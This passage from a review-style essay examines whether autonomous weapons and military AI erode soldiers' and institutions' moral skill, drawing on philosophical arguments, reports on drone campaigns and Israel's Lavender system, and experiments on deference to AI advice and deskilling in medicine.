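Both cases also depended on a drone pilot who could change course. Biggar reports Scharre's view that autonomous weapons would have difficulty recognising a genuine surrender, because this requires judging a person's intentions in a confusing scene. With such a weapon, a supervisor would have had to notice the raised hands and stop the attack in time. The Ukrainian pilots practised making a difficult moral decision that automation could have removed.

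### Machines as protection from moral injury

Practice in killing may also harm soldiers. Moral injury is lasting psychological harm from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes is wrong. Alexander lists guilt, shame, anger, loss of trust or religious faith, drug abuse and suicide among its possible signs. In *A Taste of Armageddon* (2022), Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar treat moral injury as a deterioration of character that a just society has a duty to prevent. If they are right, machines that took over the killing might protect soldiers' virtue. This challenges Vallor more deeply than the replies about drone pilots do, because the decisions that build a soldier's moral skill might damage the character that the skill is supposed to serve.

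Cappuccio and colleagues reach a more cautious conclusion than this argument might suggest. They ask whether armed forces are obliged to replace soldiers with machines, and whether other measures would prevent moral injury as well. They weigh moral injury against moral deskilling as opposite risks, and find that replacing soldiers involves "problematic trade-offs" for military virtue. Alexander says they hold that replacement is ethically imperative, which goes further than their own summary. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the Blog of the APA, argues with less hedging that there are strong moral reasons to continue developing these weapons.

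The trade-off is hard to avoid because taking the decision to kill away from soldiers may spare them guilt but also removes their practice in moral judgement. Morally injured soldiers often see clearly that something was wrong, while soldiers without moral skill may feel fine because they noticed nothing. A fall in distress after an army automated its weapons could therefore mean either that the machines had protected its soldiers or that the soldiers had become less able to recognise a wrong.

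Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, take the more pessimistic view that autonomous violence erodes the moral agency of those who kill. Alexander, a US Navy officer, questions instead whether the machines would prevent moral injury at all. He argues that operators may still feel responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, and gives three main reasons:

- Following the French philosopher Bruno Latour, he suggests that a person and a tool can act as one unit. A Marine feels responsible for where a bullet lands despite having no control over it after firing. A commander can likewise feel responsible for a Marine who breaks the laws of war.
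- Soldiers form attachments to machines. Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their robots names, sometimes held funeral-like rituals for them, and in rare cases risked their own lives to protect them.
- People blame themselves for accidents they could not prevent. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a truck driver who kills a child through no fault of his own still feels a special regret.

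Alexander calls this a "theoretical exploration". The comparison with the commander is the most convincing support, since commanders also give orders to agents whose individual actions they do not control. Grief for a bomb-disposal robot is weaker support, because being fond of a machine is different from feeling guilty about what it did.

Longo finds data on moral distress and this kind of military technology only for drone crews. One study he cites found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, but other research found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. Longo suggests that cameras can bring operators closer to the people they watch, and that operators lack the sense of moral permission that personal danger can give. These findings count against the idea that distance alone protects operators from distress. The studies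 did not test what happens when a machine makes the decision, because the drone crews still made it themselves.

Alexander also quotes Jai Galliott, who co-wrote *A Taste of Armageddon*, as suggesting that operators may suffer moral injury because an autonomous system limits their power to act on their values. This would undermine the case for replacement, since a step meant to protect soldiers would harm them.

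Even if operators feel responsible, they may still lose their moral skill. Alexander imagines a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian while its owner is riding as a passenger. The owner would probably feel terrible, but would not have become any better at driving. Similarly, a supervisor of autonomous weapons could feel guilty about a wrongful attack without having had the practice needed to recognise it in time.

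## Whether the loss lies in soldiers or institutions, and the evidence so far

Vallor and most of her critics treat moral skill as something inside the individual soldier. Hovd disagrees with Vallor about where military virtue comes from and thinks armies are more likely to go wrong in their institutions than in their soldiers' characters.

### Whether soldiers can learn military virtue only in war

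In her 2015 paper, Vallor wrote that courage and discipline become more than slogans "only in the actual practical context of war". Hovd infers that she must regard military virtue as its own kind of virtue, unrelated to civilian courage or honour. If military courage were simply courage applied to war, a reasonably good person who had never seen combat would already have most of what they needed. They would have to learn to understand an unfamiliar situation, and perhaps learn some practical skills, but would not have to build a new character.

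Hovd rejects the idea of a separate military virtue partly because it would undercut civilian oversight. If only people with experience of war could judge how soldiers use force, the US Congress would be no more able to oversee the armed forces than Vallor's inexperienced supervisors are to oversee their machines. He also finds the idea psychologically implausible. The average soldier sees so little combat that combat alone could hardly form habits, so military training must build on moral abilities recruits already have.

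Hovd's example is Hugh Thompson, whom Vallor also admires. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the Vietnamese hamlets of My Lai and My Khe. Thompson, who was supporting the operation from an observation helicopter, realised what was happening and landed between the advancing troops and fleeing villagers. Hovd looks for the source of this courage in Thompson's biography. Thompson grew up in Georgia in a family that valued discipline and integrity and denounced the racism around them, and he had been a Boy Scout and active in the Episcopal Church. Hovd asks whether it is really impossible to imagine such a person supervising autonomous weapons well.

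Vallor can accept all this about Thompson, because her argument depends on a weaker premise than the one Hovd attacks. She holds that supervisors need experience of decisions similar to the ones they oversee. This is true as long as applying good character to lethal force takes practice, even if there is no separate military form of virtue. Similarly, a kind medical student still has to learn how to tell a family that a patient is dying. Hovd comes close to conceding the point when he says that good people must learn to read a new situation, since that ability is much of what Vallor means by moral skill.

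My Lai was also unusual because it took little expertise to see that the killing was wrong. Thompson stood out because he was willing to intervene. A supervisor of autonomous weapons would more often have to judge whether four men loading a truck are fighters, and whether attacking them is worth the danger to the family next door. A good upbringing would make the supervisor want to judge correctly but would not teach them how.

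The weaker premise does not threaten civilian oversight either. Members of Congress can set rules, investigate deaths and hold commanders to account even if they cannot judge an individual strike, much as a hospital's board can oversee surgeons without knowing how to operate.

The scarcity of combat is a stronger objection to Vallor's argument. If soldiers learn to judge the use of force mainly in combat, and few of them see much of it, automation would take away little practice. If they learn this skill mainly in training, armies can preserve most of it by continuing to train. Vallor could answer that patrols and checkpoints give many soldiers real decisions about force without much fighting, but then her argument applies only to armies that automate those tasks as well.

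### How an institution can lose moral skill

Hovd keeps the idea of deskilling but looks for its cause in the institution. He points out that a person's skill depends partly on their surroundings. In 1951 and again in 1964, for example, the American professional basketball league widened the lane in front of the basket to limit tall stars such as George Mikan and Wilt Chamberlain. The players were as tall and practised as before, but their abilities gave them less of an advantage.

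Soldiers depend on their surroundings because they pursue a goal, the safety of their country, that none of them can achieve alone. Hovd takes from Thomas Aquinas the view that commanders and subordinates each need their own form of prudence, and that even obedience requires a soldier to consider whether an order serves the common good. He also draws on the theory of extended cognition, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. On this theory, a notebook that someone relies on to remember things can be part of that person's thinking. Hovd suggests that an army can be part of its soldiers' thinking in the same way. If the army changes, its soldiers may no longer act well, even if their characters stay the same.

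Autonomous weapons would change an army mainly through scale. If an army doesn't need a person for every weapon, it can attack far more often, and with less political risk because fewer of its own soldiers die. An act that was defensible a few times may be morally different when an army does it constantly, and officers may keep judging it with ideas that suited the old scale.

Hovd thinks ethical deskilling has arguably already happened in the American drone campaign. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, defended the strikes by arguing that drones did not in themselves violate the laws of war, and that the United States had attacked enemy leaders from the air since the Second World War. Hovd objects that this leaves out scale. Drones made such strikes so cheap that whole populations came to live under aircraft that might kill them. No single operator could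 see the whole campaign, so Hovd expects to find ethical deskilling among military leaders before he finds it among operators.

The danger is real, but "deskilling" is an odd name for it. Large drone campaigns were new to American officials, so they had no earlier skill at judging them to lose. They may also have understood what the campaign did to civilians and accepted it, in which case they did not lack perception. Hovd does not examine what they noticed at the time.

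Hovd also thinks it largely unproblematic for ethical knowledge to move from professionals' heads into technology and procedures, provided the institution still acts well. Braverman's machinists lost power when their knowledge was transferred this way, but an army exists to protect a country, not to preserve its members' crafts. Vallor could answer that someone must still notice when the procedures fail, and that leaders who rose through an automated army would lack the practice to do so. The loss of moral skill in soldiers, which concerns her, would then make the institutional loss that concerns Hovd more likely.

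Soldiers may also keep their moral skill but have no chance to use it. Devitt (2022) distinguishes "bad apples", who kill civilians deliberately, and "mad apples", who have lost the ability to judge, from "cooked apples", good soldiers whose armed forces have put them in a position where software nudges or coerces them into compliance. With more time and better information, a cooked apple would judge well, unlike a deskilled soldier. But in action both might approve the same bad attack, so deskilling is hard to detect from conduct alone.

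### Whether deskilling is the right concept

Guha and Galliott (2023), in *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, agree that the question is important but object to how others have asked it. They argue that deskilling may be the wrong concept for the problem, that writers obscure the issue by confusing the "warrior" with the "soldier", and that the worry rests on a highly speculative picture of autonomous weapons.

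Vallor's point about lost practice does not depend on Braverman's politics. The concept did change when she borrowed it, since the struggle he described between employers and workers has no close parallel in an army.

A common distinction is that warriors fight for personal honour, while soldiers serve a state under discipline. Vallor is mainly concerned with the ability to judge when force is justified, which a disciplined soldier needs at least as much as a warrior does. Some of her language about courage, however, can suggest that her concern is the warrior's honour, which remote and automated weapons clearly threaten.

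The charge that moral deskilling is speculative has weakened somewhat since 2023, at least for decision-support systems, which are now in heavy use. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that in the war against Iran, the American Maven Smart System gave senior commanders targeting information in minutes instead of hours or days.

Güneysu would accept the same charge if researchers had not documented deskilling in other occupations. He cites a 1996 study by Rinard of how technological change fragmented and deskilled nursing, and thinks it natural that the same would happen in the armed forces. This makes the worry reasonable. But computers can also raise skills, as Vallor accepts, so examples from other occupations cannot show whether soldiers would lose or gain skills, or whether their moral judgment would decline along with their technical skill.

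### Signature strikes and Gaza

Güneysu also offers two military cases. The first is the American practice of "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Afghanistan, in which drone crews attacked groups of men because their behaviour matched patterns associated with terrorism, often without knowing who they were. Algorithms helped find the patterns. A pilot made the final decision, and other staff watched the same video, some from other locations so that a dominant but mistaken interpretation would not sway them. The crews still killed many people who were not taking part in the fighting. Güneysu concludes that weapons with hardly any human involvement would do worse.

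That does not follow without a comparison, since someone who distrusts human judgment could draw the opposite conclusion from the same mistakes. The case is also weak evidence of deskilling, because Güneysu does not show that the crews' judgment had declined. The problem may have been the criteria their superiors gave them, which would fit Hovd's account better than Vallor's.

Güneysu believes he sees early examples of moral deskilling among Israeli soldiers in Gaza. He points to soldiers who ridiculed the dead and to a filmed demolition meant as a birthday present for a soldier's two-year-old daughter. He connects this conduct with the army's use of AI systems called the Gospel and Lavender to generate targets.

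His evidence on Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported in April 2024 that the army had given officers "sweeping approval" early in the war to adopt the system's lists of people to kill, without requiring them to check why it had picked someone or look at the underlying intelligence. One of Abraham's sources said that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the *Washington Post*, think it likely that the story of decisions in seconds was wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders demanded under Israel's rules of engagement.

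Neither Abraham's account nor that of Kahn and colleagues provides much evidence of deskilling. Officers approved targets quickly because the army let them, if Abraham is right, or because commanders had set the standard, if Kahn and colleagues are. The change also came early in the war, probably too soon for officers to have lost their judgment through disuse, unless software had already been weakening it for years.

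Güneysu names several other causes: the great asymmetry between the two sides, operators' lack of dangerous combat experience, harsh rules of engagement that predate the war, and a growing acceptance of violence in Israeli politics. He insists that automation played a huge role, but says further research is needed to establish how much of the dehumanisation is due to AI. The other causes explain the conduct at least as well, and they explain the filmed demolition better, since nothing suggests that software took that decision away from anyone. To isolate the effect of AI, a researcher would have to compare units that worked under the same orders with and without it.

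### Experiments on deference to AI

Experiments can make such comparisons, though in much simpler settings. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated drone strikes, with instructions reminding participants that a mistake could kill children. In each of twelve trials, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each image marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

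| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a university laboratory | 423, online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct answers after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people were initially right about two-thirds of the time, but their accuracy fell below chance when the robot disagreed with them. They deferred even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes. But they were only moderately confident in their first answers and never learned which answers were right, so it was not foolish to take a second opinion. Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser, so the results do not show that people defer more to machines than to other people. The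 participants were not soldiers, and the task did not resemble real military procedures.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared the effects of advice from an AI and from a human analyst among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was correct or incorrect at random, and could change their answer. They changed it in 23% of rounds, including those in which the adviser agreed with them. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to the overconfidence of beginners.

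In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets also changed their answers more often after advice from a thoroughly tested adviser (8.5% of cases) than from one still in testing (4.6%), while civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

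These results somewhat support the idea that armies can train officers not to rely on AI too much. They do not prove it, because people who choose West Point may differ from their peers before they arrive, and the two groups took the test three years apart. The cadets were also no better at accepting good advice, which both groups failed to follow in about 45% of trials. That mistake can also kill, and Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it.

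All three experiments measure whether people defer to an adviser about a fact, such as whose aircraft is in a picture. Someone might defer too easily about facts and still judge well what to do. A single session also cannot show that anyone's ability has declined.

### Measured loss of skill in medicine

Medical researchers have looked for such a decline among doctors who use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, they compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures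 before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after.

The doctors may have come to depend on the AI within months. But the study was not a randomised trial, and the season or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial of AI in colonoscopy found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and reported the results in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Among the less experienced doctors, the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least five millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after the AI was removed. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate after AI was not significantly different from the rate before it. The experienced doctors' results barely changed.

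The trial was small, and three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, so it could have missed a modest decline. It also provides little evidence about people who never learn to do the task without the machine, because every doctor had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began.

People may also pick up a machine's mistakes. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants who had classified images with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it, including on ambiguous images. An officer who had worked for years with software that was too quick to label men as fighters might make the same mistake without it.

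Finding a polyp is a technical skill, and a doctor can usually confirm afterwards whether a growth was there. The comparison with soldiers is still useful for one part of moral skill, noticing things, but much less useful for deciding what to do about them.

### Cadets' moral judgment after three months with a robot

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) come closer to Vallor's question in *Robots in the moral loop*, because they tested the moral judgment of future officers after a long period of work with a machine. For three months, 62 American military cadets practised command and control in a simulator, 41 with a humanoid robot as adviser and 21 with a human adviser.

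At the end, each cadet faced an imaginary war with five options. Sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians would kill about six million people, and sacrificing all the civilians would kill about four million, with compromises in between. The cadets chose once without advice, again after their adviser advised them to minimise total deaths, and a third time after it advised them to minimise civilian deaths.

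Thirty cadets changed their choices after the first advice, and the robot was about as persuasive as the human (49% and 48%). Many cadets resisted this advice on principle, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." After the opposite advice, 28 of the 30 who had switched changed their choice again, and 16 returned to their original choice. As a group, the cadets ended slightly more protective of civilians than they started.

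The machine easily swayed the cadets' choices, but a human adviser swayed them just as easily. It is unclear whether three months with the machine changed their moral judgment, because Tossell and colleagues did not test the cadets at the start and had no group that worked without an adviser. They acknowledge that the shifts might reflect either moral learning or the influence of an adviser the cadets trusted. To detect moral deskilling, they would have needed to test the cadets without advice before and after the three months, and compare them with others who had made the decisions alone during that time. None of the other studies described here did this with soldiers either.
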